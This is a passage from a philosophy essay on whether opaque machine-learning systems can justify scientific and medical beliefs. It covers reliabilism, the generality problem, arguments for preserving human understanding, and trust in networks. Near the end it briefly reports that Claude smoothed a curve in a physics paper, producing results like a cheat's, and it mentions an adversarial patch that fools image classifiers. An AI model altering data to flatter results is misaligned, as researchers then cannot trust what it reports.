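Experts are another source of reliability, because they choose a model's assumptions and judge whether its results are believable. Physicians and chemists helped to develop BenevolentAI's software, and Richardson's team could see from the graph why baricitinib looked promising. It blocks a protein that helps the virus enter cells and others that carry signals in the immune system, while several rival drugs blocked only the entry protein. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge a rather weak source because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, but offer no way to measure the difference. They add that experts matter more in climate science because there is little data to validate against.

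Baricitinib is an easy case for computational reliabilism, because the experts partly understood the result before anyone had tested it on patients. The retinal networks are a harder case. They did well in tests on new patients, but ophthalmologists couldn't do the task themselves, so they couldn't independently judge whether a given prediction was believable. The further a machine outperforms people, the less their judgement of its output can add, and the more justification has to depend on the other sources.

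### From simulations to machine learning

Durán's 2025 chapter extends the view to machine learning and sorts the evidence into three types of "reliability indicators". The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy, testing and the handling of data. The second is scientific practice, meaning how well a system draws on established theories, concepts and expertise. The third is social, as other researchers debate the results, repeat the tests and decide which errors they can tolerate. In the debate about baricitinib, researchers pointed out that the drug can weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes, and so may harm patients whose immune systems are already weak.

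Durán also changes what he means by reliability. In an unpublished draft, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, he treats it as how often a system has been right, but in the chapter he treats it as a propensity, meaning how often the system would be right over an appropriate range of cases. A new thermometer from a good factory can be reliable in the second sense before anybody has used it.

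The extra indicators are meant to deal with systems that score well for bad reasons. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs, roughly 730 of which showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. They reported that it could tell criminals from other people by their faces, with an AUC of 0.954. To check that the network hadn't just memorised the photographs, they shuffled the labels at random and retrained it, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still denies that the network's classification of a man as a criminal justifies anyone in believing that he is one. Whether someone is a criminal depends on laws and social circumstances, and nothing in the network connected faces with either.

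It isn't clear how much Durán is asking for. He may object to the lack of any theory only because it is a warning that the accuracy won't last. For example, the two sets of photographs could differ in some way that has nothing to do with crime, and shuffling the labels wouldn't reveal it. A reliabilist can accept this objection, because it concerns how often the network would be right about other people's photographs. But Durán sometimes seems to want a connection with established science in addition to reliability. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI's software that only analyses data, with no medical theory built in, and says researchers shouldn't accept its choice of drug at face value. They would have to fit it into what they know about the disease and run clinical trials. This is still reliabilism if good trials would be enough, but if researchers must also be able to fit the result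 into existing theory, he has conceded a good deal to people who think understanding is indispensable.

### Rare but serious errors

Reliabilists usually count how often a method is right. In a 2020 lecture, Humphreys objected that they should also consider how bad its errors are, and that one outrageous error can be enough to make a method unreliable. Durán gives the example of the first Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to store a number for the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format that can't hold anything above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well, without properly checking that it suited the new rocket's flight.

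Durán replies that what people should conclude from an error depends on its cause. If the fault was random, they can put the error down to bad luck and keep their opinion of the system. He proposes running the program again under similar conditions and treating the fault as systematic if the same error comes back. This test won't help much with neural networks, because most of them give the same output every time for the same input, so almost every error would count as systematic. One of Durán's reviewers also pointed out that nobody could relaunch that rocket.

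Sometimes a program stops working well because conditions have changed, as a face-recognition program might when people begin wearing masks. Durán thinks its users should then suspend their belief in its reliability, not abandon it, until people stop wearing masks or a new version can recognise masked faces. In other cases, people were relying on the wrong evidence all along, as with the network that was said to recognise criminals, and they should replace that evidence with something better.

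Some errors are so hard to foresee that nobody tests for them. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because the prescriptions for her pets were in her name. In such cases, Durán would let doctors and scientists override the program after investigating, which he admits is a partial return to human judgement. This also depends on someone noticing the error, which may require knowing the right answer independently of the program.

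Humphreys's objection seems to combine two points. The first is about how much harm an error does, which matters when someone decides whether to use a method but doesn't change how likely the next output is to be right. The second is that an absurd error can be evidence about the method's other outputs. A radiologist who mistakes a knee for a lung has made only one mistake, but it gives colleagues reason to wonder what he has been looking at in other images. Reliabilists can accept both points, but they then have to consider the content of errors as well as their number.

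### The argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors have always relied on treatments they couldn't explain, and that they were often right to. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and are still unsure why it works. London traces the idea back to Aristotle, who observed that people with experience but no theory often get better results than people who know only the theory.

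Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to milder operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial, however, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had higher rates of cancer and death than those who didn't, and the organisers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never get approval. An engineer can trust a theory of bridges because it is nearly complete, but most theories of disease are far from complete.

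London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation. He adds that even experienced doctors often can't say how they weigh a patient's age, sex and other illnesses. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he also notes that statistical formulas often outperform clinicians, who tend to overrate their own judgement. If hospitals choose a less accurate program because it is easier to explain, some patients will get worse diagnoses, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

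One reply is that an accurate program does no good if doctors won't use it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that clinicians may prefer systems they can interpret, and that this preference alone should influence how designers build them. This is a sensible point about getting doctors to use a program, but it doesn't show that an unexplained diagnosis is less likely to be true.

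A more serious problem is that the comparison with drugs sets a higher standard than most networks have met. Doctors accept lithium because of what happens to patients who take it. A network that does well on stored photographs is more like a drug that works in a laboratory dish, and even among drugs that reach the last stage of human trials, half fail. To match the evidence for lithium, a network would need a trial comparing the patients of doctors who used it with the patients of doctors who didn't. Photographs also vary with the camera and the patients, whereas a lithium tablet is much the same in every hospital. London could agree with all of this, since he asks for careful testing himself. His examples do show that people can be justified in believing that something works without knowing why.

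### Which process, and which patients?

Reliabilism faces another difficulty, the generality problem, which philosophers were debating well before anyone applied the theory to machine learning. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it in 1998. Any belief can be attributed to many different processes, depending on how broadly one describes the way it was formed. The woman who recognised her brother was using her hearing, and she was also recognising a relative's voice on a bad line. These processes may not be equally reliable, so Goldman's theory needs to specify which one determines whether her belief is justified.

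Suppose a network examines a photograph of a 70-year-old woman's retina and reports that she has an eye disease. Her clinic uses an unusual camera, and she has a cataract. Before the clinic bought the network, its makers had tested it on 10,000 patients, with these invented results:

| Patients in the test | Number | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 95% |
| Over 65 | 2,000 | 91% |
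| Photographed with the unusual camera | 500 | 88% |
| Over 65, with that camera | 100 | 70% |
| Over 65, with that camera and a cataract | 3 | 2 of 3 |

The woman belongs to all five groups, so her doctor could quote an error rate of 5%, 9%, 12% or 30% for the same diagnosis. Narrowing the group further doesn't solve the problem. The last row has too few patients to give a meaningful rate, and in a group containing only this woman, the network is right either every time or never. Every true belief would then be justified and every false one unjustified, so the theory would no longer distinguish good grounds from luck.

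Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, replied in 2024 that reliabilists need a method for choosing the range of cases over which they measure reliability. This is easier for machines than for people, because testers can run a network with fixed weights on any group they like, which they can't do with someone's memory or hearing. A common-sense rule is to use the narrowest group that differs in ways likely to matter and still has enough members. For the woman, that would be the 100 patients over 65 photographed with the unusual camera. A doctor who knew about the 30% error rate should be much less confident than one who knew only the headline figure.

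The rule depends on knowing which differences matter, and the makers might never have thought of recording the camera. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, shows how this can go wrong. According to Durán, it did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. He concludes that a system may be only locally reliable. (Disagreement with local doctors doesn't prove that Watson was wrong, but it does show that the American results couldn't be taken for granted elsewhere.)

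I think computational reliabilism can answer the generality problem only if it states the conditions under which a system is reliable. Saying that a network is reliable is too vague to justify a belief about a particular patient. Knowing that it is right 70% of the time about patients like her can justify a suitably cautious belief, but someone has to decide what "like her" means, and some knowledge of how the network works would help them.

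### How anyone knows that a process is reliable

Suppose two hospitals each buy a diagnostic network after reading a brochure, and neither tests it. One network is excellent and the other is poor. On Goldman's theory, doctors using the excellent network are justified in believing its diagnoses and doctors using the poor one aren't, though all of them have been equally careless. Goldman accepts this result because, on his theory, a person can be justified without knowing that the process is reliable. He may be right about the woman on the phone, but hospitals and scientists need some way to tell whether the systems they use are reliable.

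Durán and Formanek agree with Goldman that a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's result without checking its steps. Unlike him, they argue that if she claims the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons have to be reliable too. In their example, a simulation starts by placing people at random. If the program that generates the random numbers is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however well the rest of the simulation works. So each piece of evidence needs support from another, and they admit that they can't say where this ends.

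No theory of knowledge deals with this regress easily. People who insist on understanding face it too, since they need some reason to trust their own reasoning. In practice, the chain of justification is often short. The retinal networks were tested against patients' recorded sex, which anyone can read without understanding a network. The chain is longer for a forecast of the climate in 2100, because no one can look up the answer yet and researchers must depend more on one another's expertise and on methods that worked for other questions. The objection therefore limits where computational reliabilism is useful, but doesn't defeat it. The view works best when people can get the right answers to a fair sample of cases in some other way.

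The doctors at the two hospitals can meet this requirement without following a network's arithmetic. But computational reliabilism still requires them to understand how the network was tested, or to trust someone who does.

### From belief to action

A doctor can be justified in believing a diagnosis but not in acting on it. Suppose a reliable network gives a mole a 98% chance of being harmless. The doctor is justified in thinking that the mole is probably harmless, but she might be right to remove it anyway, because the operation is minor and a missed cancer could kill the patient. If the operation were dangerous, the same belief could be a reason to leave the mole alone. The patient's wishes matter too, and the doctor can't learn those from the network, however accurate it is.

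Durán and Jongsma themselves hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to be morally justified in giving a treatment, so doctors still have to deliberate about what to do. They also worry that if decisions are left to a program, medical staff may never be properly trained to make them. Other critics of reliabilism argued in 2020 that people already take a reliabilist attitude to machine learning without saying so. They also argued that when a decision needs a moral justification, the machine's output must have a "wrapper" of human procedures.

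In practice, belief and action are harder to separate than this suggests. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, agree with the distinction in general but observe that it isn't always clear-cut in medicine. A case that London discusses shows how easily people can move from believing a prediction to acting on it. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. This fitted the records, because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. The network reliably predicted how patients fared under existing treatment, but a doctor who used it to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that lowered their risk. Caruana's group chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

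None of this refutes the claim that reliability justifies belief, since even a diagnosis that a doctor fully understands doesn't settle what to do. But it does mean that a network's being usually right isn't enough to show that the hospital should do what it recommends. In a review of the arguments about medical AI, Blackman likewise finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation. If a person makes the decision, they can still consider what to do about an unexplained diagnosis. For some decisions, having a person decide may not be enough. If a judge keeps a man in prison because a program rates him as dangerous, the man can reasonably ask why, and hearing that the program is usually right would give him nothing about his own case to dispute.

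## The view that human understanding cannot be given up

A prisoner who is told only that a program is usually right doesn't know the reasons for its result, so can't dispute them. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) is by Hoda Heidari, a machine learning researcher, and Aydin Mohseni, a philosopher, both at Carnegie Mellon University. They think a whole society could end up in a similar position. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly. It can supply a vaccine against a new virus, or the structure of a protein that nobody has yet imaged. But it never explains why its answers are right, and people may be unable to work that out.

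They say that most of us would use the oracle's answers, and that we should. But nobody could explain why the vaccine works, and nobody could carry on if the oracle disappeared. People would still have to decide what to ask it and what its answers mean for them.

To match the oracle, Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than people at the core tasks of science. They want an argument that doesn't weaken as networks improve, as Golubeva's case for understanding does because it relied on networks that made mistakes. Their assumption covers only the AI's competence, not whether it would pursue human aims.

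Heidari and Mohseni conclude that science must keep producing understanding that people share and pass on, however much knowledge machines hold. They would keep the oracle's answers and have people work on understanding them. The writer David Weinberger, quoted in *Our Machines Now Have Knowledge We'll Never Understand* (Clark, 2017), raised the stricter possibility of refusing to rely on models that nobody can understand. People would then give up some knowledge on purpose, as courts do when they exclude evidence so that the police have no incentive to gather it illegally.

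### What people would have to keep

Heidari and Mohseni divide understanding into three abilities. Comprehension is the ability to explain a result, along with its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a result and, if necessary, reject it. Capability retention is a community's ability to keep doing the work without depending wholly on one AI system. For example, a laboratory might use a program to predict which alloys will crack. The staff may be able to explain last week's prediction but unable to tell whether it is wrong, and in ten years there may be nobody there who knows how to test an alloy without the program. Heidari and Mohseni expect comprehension to survive more often than the other two abilities.

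No single person needs all of this, because specialists can each hold a part, so long as people together hold all the parts and teach them to the next generation. On this view, it does no harm that Schwartz doesn't follow the proof of Fermat's last theorem, because other mathematicians do. He asked whether whoever understands has to be human, and Heidari and Mohseni answer yes. If an AI alone understood how the world works, people could use it to control nature, but they couldn't explain or predict the world themselves, or contest claims about it.

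People who hold this view give three reasons to care about human understanding: it is valuable for its own sake, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society needs it to govern itself. How much each reason supports the view depends partly on what understanding is and how people get it, and philosophers disagree about both.

### Progress as knowledge or as understanding

Bird holds in *What is Scientific Progress?* (2007) that science progresses precisely when it accumulates knowledge. On that account, every answer people learned from the oracle would be progress. Heidari and Mohseni prefer Finnur Dellsén's account in *Scientific Progress* (2016), on which science progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world.

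Dellsén argues from cases in which people gain knowledge without understanding. A satirical article reported that births outside Berlin's hospitals had risen along with the number of storks around the city. The correlation was real, so the article's readers learned something true, but they couldn't use it to explain or predict anything. Dellsén denies that this was scientific progress. Bird himself had imagined researchers counting and classifying the grains of sand on a beach, and he granted that their work would add little to progress, though it might add many facts.

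Einstein's 1905 paper on particles suspended in a liquid is an opposite case, because it was plainly progress even though he arguably knew neither that his theory was true nor that the movement he was explaining was real. He showed that if heat is the motion of molecules, the molecules should jostle the particles enough for the movement to be visible under a microscope. But many physicists still doubted that molecules existed, and Einstein wrote that he had too little information to say whether the movement he predicted was what microscopists already called Brownian motion.

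A defender of Bird could say that Einstein did gain some knowledge, namely that the theory would explain the movement if the theory were true and the movement real. Dellsén replies with a medieval belief that hot goat's blood splits diamonds. A scholar who had a false theory to explain this supposed effect would have gained the same kind of conditional knowledge, and nobody would call that progress.

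Park (2020), in *Scientific Understanding, Fictional Understanding, and Scientific Progress*, objects that understanding as Dellsén defines it requires neither belief nor justification, so it could explain progress only in science fiction. This is a real worry about explanations nobody has checked. Heidari and Mohseni avoid it by counting a result as understood only if someone has also verified it.

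Dellsén's account helps Heidari and Mohseni less than they suggest. He counts someone who can predict changes in the weather from barometer readings as partly understanding the weather, even if she can't explain it. Heidari and Mohseni are mainly interested in grasping why a result holds, which is more demanding. The oracle's vaccine also differs from the storks, because a doctor who knows that it works can predict who will stay healthy. Dellsén says that merely being told what explains the length of a flagpole's shadow gives a person no understanding of it. But a doctor who had learned how a network's outputs vary from patient to patient might be much like the woman with the barometer.

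He also limits his account to progress in how science represents the world, so it doesn't imply that cures matter less than explanations. He says that collecting raw data can promote progress without being progress, and Heidari and Mohseni similarly treat an unexplained AI result as "potential" progress. This seems a reasonable description of the oracle's vaccine, but it leaves open how much effort should go into turning potential progress into actual progress.

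### Whether an oracle could pass understanding on

The oracle in the thought experiment gives no reasons, but real AI systems often do. If a machine's explanations could help people understand its results, people would have less need to work the results out themselves.

Philosophers have long debated whether one person can give another understanding by telling them something, though usually without machines in mind. Alison Hills, much of whose work is about morality, thinks not. Jones and Schroeter (2014) report her view that testimony can transfer knowledge of moral reasons but not understanding of them. She holds that understanding requires abilities that come from practice, such as explaining and drawing conclusions about similar cases. In a standard example, someone hears that faulty wiring burned a house down but has no idea how wiring could start a fire. She has learned the cause, but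 she couldn't say whether the house next door is at risk.

Kenneth Boyd, in *Testifying Understanding* (2015), replies that people can pass on understanding when the matter is easy enough to understand. In Boyd's example, a newcomer to baseball sees a pitcher deliberately let a batter walk to first base and asks why. A friend explains that this batter is very good, the next one is fairly poor, and the fielding side needs only one more out. The newcomer now seems to understand the decision and could probably predict a similar one.

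Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, adds that pessimists such as Hills oversimplify testimony. They imagine a speaker stating a fact and a hearer believing it, but people who explain something also use comparisons and answer questions. He also doubts that abilities always take practice. The cook Jacques Pépin teaches people to judge how well done a piece of meat is by comparing it with the muscle below their thumb, which gets firmer as they touch the thumb to each finger in turn. Someone who has heard this can do it on the first try.

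The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Boyd claims only that people can pass on understanding that is easy, or easy for a particular expert. The newcomer to baseball already knew what a base was and that each side wants to stop the other from scoring. If a result is hard, hearers may need years of practice before they get much from an explanation, which is roughly Hills's point. The best top-quark networks may owe their advantage to thousands of faint correlations, and if so, no explanation of it would be easy for anyone.

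Heidari and Mohseni say that if AI interprets a study's results, the scientists have testimony rather than understanding. This is true of scientists who simply accept the interpretation, but if Boyd and Hazlett are right, it need not be true of those who question the AI until they can explain the results themselves. Heidari and Mohseni allow for this elsewhere, when they say that people can gain genuine understanding with AI's help.

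### A test for delegating research

Heidari and Mohseni turn their view into a test with two parts. Researchers should hand a task to AI only if scientists as a community can still explain the results, defend them and challenge them without the AI's help, and won't lose the skills this takes. And people who are accountable for their decisions must go on judging which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes. (Heidari discloses that the wording of the test came from the language model Claude and that she adopted it with minor changes. The thesis and the outline of the argument were her own. This seems to pass the test, provided that she and Mohseni can defend it without Claude.)

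On this view, researchers can usually let an AI screen papers for a systematic review, in which they gather all the studies on a question and work out what they show together. Suppose a team wants to know whether a drug prevents strokes, and a search turns up 8,000 papers. The team decides what counts as a relevant study, and an AI picks out the 60 that qualify. The researchers then read those 60, compare them and draw the conclusions. They can still defend the review, because they chose the question themselves and because the understanding comes mainly from putting the studies together rather than from finding them. New researchers would still need to learn to screen papers, or in time nobody could tell when the AI had wrongly left one out.

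Now suppose the team gives the 60 studies to the AI and asks what they mean. The AI correctly answers that the drug works only in people under 70. If the team publishes this on the AI's word, it can't answer a reviewer who asks whether the older patients were sicker. The community couldn't defend the claim, so the task fails the first part of the test. If the AI also decides whether the benefit is worth the side effects, the task fails the second part too, because that judgment depends on what people value.

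The paper advises researchers to form their own interpretation before asking an AI for others, since seeing the AI's interpretation first can anchor theirs. It acknowledges that nobody else can see whether they followed this order, so it proposes checks that other people can make, such as asking the researchers to defend their interpretation without AI.

### Illusions of understanding

That kind of check matters because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that AI could give scientists "illusions of understanding", making them think they understand more about the world than they do. A researcher who reads a fluent summary of why an alloy cracks may feel she understands it, until a colleague asks what would happen in a colder climate and she can't answer.

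Comprehension may be the easiest part of understanding to fake, because a person can repeat an explanation without being able to use it. Hazlett describes a similar problem with human experts, whose statements laypeople often wrongly think they understand. Heidari and Mohseni propose that doctoral students defend their methods aloud, carry out analyses in front of examiners and criticise work they haven't seen before. These are good tests of what a student can do alone, but they wouldn't reveal an illusion of understanding that the examiners shared.

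Messeri and Crockett also warned that some methods and questions could crowd out others. If every laboratory asks the same system what to study next, researchers may all overlook the same possibilities, leaving nobody to notice them. Heidari and Mohseni cite research that associates AI use with a narrower range of topics across science. They grant that this evidence concerns current tools and that better systems might deliberately vary their suggestions, so they don't base their argument on it.

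### Understanding for its own sake

If understanding is worth having in itself, people could get every correct answer from the oracle and still be missing something. Heidari and Mohseni follow philosophers who hold that understanding is valuable because it is an achievement. Critics reply that it often isn't one. In Hazlett's example, someone comes home to find a pillow in tatters and the dog chewing a scrap of it, and understands at once what happened. This is a fair objection to a general theory of understanding, but working out why the oracle's vaccine works would presumably be much harder.

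A bigger problem is that this reason by itself supports learning why results hold, but not necessarily doing the research. If an AI can discover a result and then teach it, people might get the same understanding from a good course. They would miss the satisfaction of discovery, which matters to scientists, but it isn't obvious why taxpayers should fund slower research to provide it.

Understanding for its own sake also cannot justify withholding a treatment that works. An explanation found in 2040 is about as satisfying as one found in 2030, but patients who die in the meantime benefit from neither. People who value understanding in this way should fund research into how the treatment works after it is in use, much as they fund astronomy while hospitals are short of money.

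### Catching and correcting failures

A more practical reason for wanting understanding is that it helps people notice, explain and correct errors. Even a system that outperforms people today may become less accurate in a new field, or may pursue aims that people don't share. Heidari and Mohseni argue that detecting such problems requires a check that doesn't depend entirely on the system itself, and that for now such a check needs people who understand the subject. Schwartz, for example, found errors in Claude's physics that two other language models had missed.

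The authors partly concede that this reason would lapse if people could confirm the system's reliability independently. They say it would "weigh less" if someone solved the problem of getting AI to pursue human aims and others could verify the solution. A reliabilist could go further, because there are already independent checks that don't require understanding the result. For example, a clinical trial doesn't depend on the AI that proposed the drug, and the doctors who run it don't have to understand the drug as long as they understand trials.

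That answer works best when the outcomes arrive soon and future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a trial lasts two years and the drug damages the kidneys after ten. Someone who knew how the drug works might have thought to monitor patients' kidneys, while the trial alone would not reveal the danger. They might also have been wrong, as doctors were about vitamins. Understanding offers an extra chance of catching a failure, which is most useful when failures are slow to appear or hard to reverse.

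A perfectly reliable oracle could also become unavailable if the company that runs it went bankrupt or a foreign government cut off access. Evidence of its accuracy would not help people who had forgotten how to do without it. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes how people could lose that ability without anyone intending it. If an AI does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university may sensibly hire fewer students. Output rises at first, but later there are fewer trained scientists, and eventually too few people have the expertise to evaluate and correct the AI.

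There are early signs that people lose skills in this way, or never acquire them. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, mention a study of experienced doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After a few months of routine AI assistance, the doctors found fewer growths without it than they had before. Other things may have changed over those months, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which programmers learned a new software library. Those with AI assistance understood the library less well afterwards and were worse at finding errors, and they didn't save a significant amount of time.

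This is a strong argument for preserving skills, but it doesn't require people to understand every result. A navy can guard against the loss of satellite navigation by making sure some officers on each ship can steer by the stars. Similarly, science might need only enough people who could take up each field again if they had to.

### Governing ourselves

The last of the three reasons is political. Heidari and Mohseni hold that a society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and that people can't contest or correct what they don't understand. They imagine an AI that knows human values perfectly and could choose research questions better than funders do. They would welcome its suggestions, but they say letting it decide would be like cancelling an election because a computer can predict the winner. Even if the prediction is certain to be right, the winner's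 authority comes from people having deliberated and voted.

The comparison is a good reason for people to keep making the decisions even if the AI is reliable, but a weaker reason for them to understand how things work. Citizens vote on health budgets without knowing any biochemistry. Suppose a town asks the oracle what will happen if it builds a dam and if it doesn't, and the oracle correctly lists the effects on floods, fish, farms and electricity bills. The townspeople can then argue about which outcome they prefer, even though none of them could have worked out any of the effects themselves.

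They would be worse off in one respect, because an oracle that only answers questions is limited by the questions people can think of. Someone who understood rivers might suggest restoring the marshes upstream, an option nobody had thought to ask about. If the oracle suggests the options as well, it has begun to shape the decision. So self-government does need some people who understand rivers, whom the others can consult. Heidari and Mohseni use this reason mainly to support the second part of their test, about who makes the decisions, and rely on the other two reasons for the part about understanding.

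### The cost in lives

The most serious objection to insisting on research that people lead and understand is that it could lead to deaths. If AI working alone could cure a disease years sooner, patients might die during the delay.

Heidari and Mohseni reply that their framework doesn't restrict which technologies society may use. If trials show that an AI's treatment works, doctors can prescribe it at once, as they did with lithium, while the scientific record labels it as not yet understood. They add that using what nobody understands makes people less able to anticipate and correct the consequences. In the extreme, they say, humanity's survival requires people who could rebuild or replace the systems it depends on.

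The first of these replies deals with delays in using a treatment but not with delays in finding one. Suppose a disease kills 10,000 people a year. An AI working alone would find a treatment in one year, while a human team that insisted on choosing the methods and interpreting the results itself would take three. For those two extra years there would be no treatment to prescribe, and 20,000 more people would die.

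The paper proposes an "urgent-need track" for such cases. People still decide which questions to pursue, but researchers may hand even the interpretation of results to machines and leave understanding until later. The stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their representatives must agree through a democratic process, and the researchers must disclose what they have done. These results then get priority when others work on explanations.

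It isn't clear which cases count as exceptional. Many common diseases kill more than 10,000 people a year. If they all qualify, the exception covers much of medical research, and if they don't, the objection still applies to those left out. A democratic decision also takes time, and in the example more than 800 people would die during each month of debate. Heidari and Mohseni can fairly reply that somebody will decide to put speed before understanding anyway, and that it is better to do so openly. They also admit that, despite their replies, money spent explaining one treatment can't be spent searching for another. Their case for spending it on explanation is strongest where a hidden failure would do great harm, and rather weak where a treatment is safe, well tested and easy to stop.

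### Understanding that science has already lost

Another objection is that scientists have always given up some understanding, and science has continued. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Perhaps Heidari and Mohseni are just attached to the way science happens to work now.

People who hold this view see two differences between AI and earlier tools. First, when researchers stopped doing their own calculations, the understanding passed to other people, such as the statisticians who designed the software, and anyone who doubted a result could ask them. AI can take over a task without anyone gaining the understanding it used to require. Second, earlier tools did one step and left people to judge the outcome, whereas AI may do the whole job, including the checking that would otherwise reveal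 its mistakes.

The first difference is one of degree, because understanding did not always pass safely to a specialist in the past. Workers have let crafts die out, and nobody has ever fully understood how the drug lithium works. Still, there are reports of a gap in understanding with AI. According to Chuma and colleagues, the mathematician Terence Tao has observed that solutions found with AI often come from people who can't answer questions about them or give talks on them, and that fewer seminars and collaborations follow.

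The second and more important difference is that AI may also take over judging the output. A researcher who can't follow her statistical software can still see that it has given a patient a negative age, because checking the output is still her job. If AI does the checking, she may never look at the output. She could consult a second AI, as Schwartz did, but it may share the first one's mistakes. Heidari and Mohseni add that a human expert can be held responsible for a bad answer and has a reputation to lose. Current AI systems have no reputation to lose, and people can hold the companies that build them responsible but not the systems themselves.

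## The view that machines cannot be trusted as people are

Scientists take most of what they believe from other people, usually without checking it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig wrote that he believed many things without having evidence for them himself. He could imagine gathering the evidence for some of them, but, as Almassi notes in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* (2007), the world is too large and one mind too limited to gather it all. Specialists are in the same position. One of Hardwig's examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, each of whom had to trust the others for parts of the work.

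Hardwig suggested that either only the group knows the result, or each physicist knows it even though her justification rests partly on trust in her colleagues. In a second paper, in 1991, he called the trustworthiness of a community's members "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

Several philosophers argue that even if a physicist may believe a figure because a colleague worked it out in a way she can't check, it doesn't follow that she may believe one from a network she can't check. Hardwig's own work gives them a reason. He held that a chain of appeals to authority "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". In the physicist's case, that person is her colleague. Heidari and Mohseni likewise say that depending on a human expert is acceptable because the understanding still exists in someone whom others can question. When nobody understands a network's output,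 the chain doesn't end with such a person.

### Trust and reliance

Another reason to reject the inference comes from the moral philosopher Annette Baier, who argued in 1986 that people use the word "trust" for two different attitudes. C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with a lecturer who notices that a colleague walks past his door at five to twelve every day, and uses this as his signal to leave for class. If she doesn't come by one day, he may be disappointed, but he has no complaint against her. If she had promised to knock and then didn't, he could feel betrayed. Baier would say he only relied on her habit, but would have trusted her promise. Baier thought people could rely on objects but never trust them.

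Philosophers disagree about what makes betrayal possible. Baier thought that people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill. Katherine Hawley thought that they believe the person has made a commitment and rely on that person to keep it. A thermometer has no goodwill and makes no commitments, and most philosophers would say the same of a neural network.

Scientists need to trust one another, not just rely on one another, because people can cheat. A colleague might invent data, steal an idea or skip a tedious check, and collaborators without her expertise might never find out. A network can produce the same results as a cheat, as Claude did when it smoothed the curve in Schwartz's paper, even though it may seem to need less trust because it has no career to advance. Nobody can count on its conscience or fear of disgrace to prevent such results.

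### Someone to vouch for every part

In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues that opaque networks violate an assumption that philosophers of science had made without noticing. Most of these philosophers accept that collaborative science depends on trust in the moral sense. Checks support this trust, since scientists document their work so that others can examine it, and reviewers do so before publication. But the checks also depend on trust, because the reviewers have to be honest and thorough.

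Scientific instruments used to fit this account easily. A biologist who can't explain how her microscope works trusts the people who designed and built it, who understand it and can take responsibility for it. But if a network is essentially opaque, even its developers can't fully grasp how it reaches its outputs. Koskinen concludes that the biologist can't trust anyone to have all the relevant knowledge, so she relies on the network blindly.

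The problem extends to value judgments. Researchers often have to decide which errors to risk, for example when they set how much evidence of harm is enough to call a chemical dangerous. Torsten Wilholt has argued that collaborators must trust one another to make such decisions acceptably. A trained network may make similar trade-offs in ways that nobody chose, and then nobody can take full responsibility for them.

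One way around this problem is to treat a scientist and her network as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for the whole. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the person is in a position to respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that users of opaque networks are in that position. She describes a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image-recognition programs label a picture as a toaster whatever else is in it. A scientist will notice if a program labels a seagull as a toaster, but she may not notice a subtler mistake.

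The philosopher Andy Clark thinks an extended agent doesn't need to monitor all its parts, because people don't monitor their own memories. Koskinen replies that scientists don't accept the products of opaque minds without further justification either. Historians, for instance, know too much about memory to treat recollections as unquestionable evidence. A chemist can get an idea from a dream, but she has to justify it in public by other means. Koskinen doesn't object to scientists using a network in the same way, to suggest ideas that they then test separately, but she does object when its output is their only justification.

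Her standard for taking responsibility may be too demanding. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that developers can be responsible for what an opaque system does. It adds that some uncertainty is inevitable even when people do all the work, because any conclusion drawn from a sample may be wrong. People hold a dog's owner responsible for its bites without expecting the owner to understand its brain. If responsibility required full understanding, a company could escape blame by selling something it didn't understand. But just as an owner can be responsible for a bite without having known the dog would bite, developers can be responsible for a system's output while scientists still need a reason to believe it.

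### Neither an instrument nor an expert

In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (2022), Duede thinks scientists can be justified in believing that a deep network (one with many layers) is reliable, but not in the way they are justified in believing an instrument or an expert.

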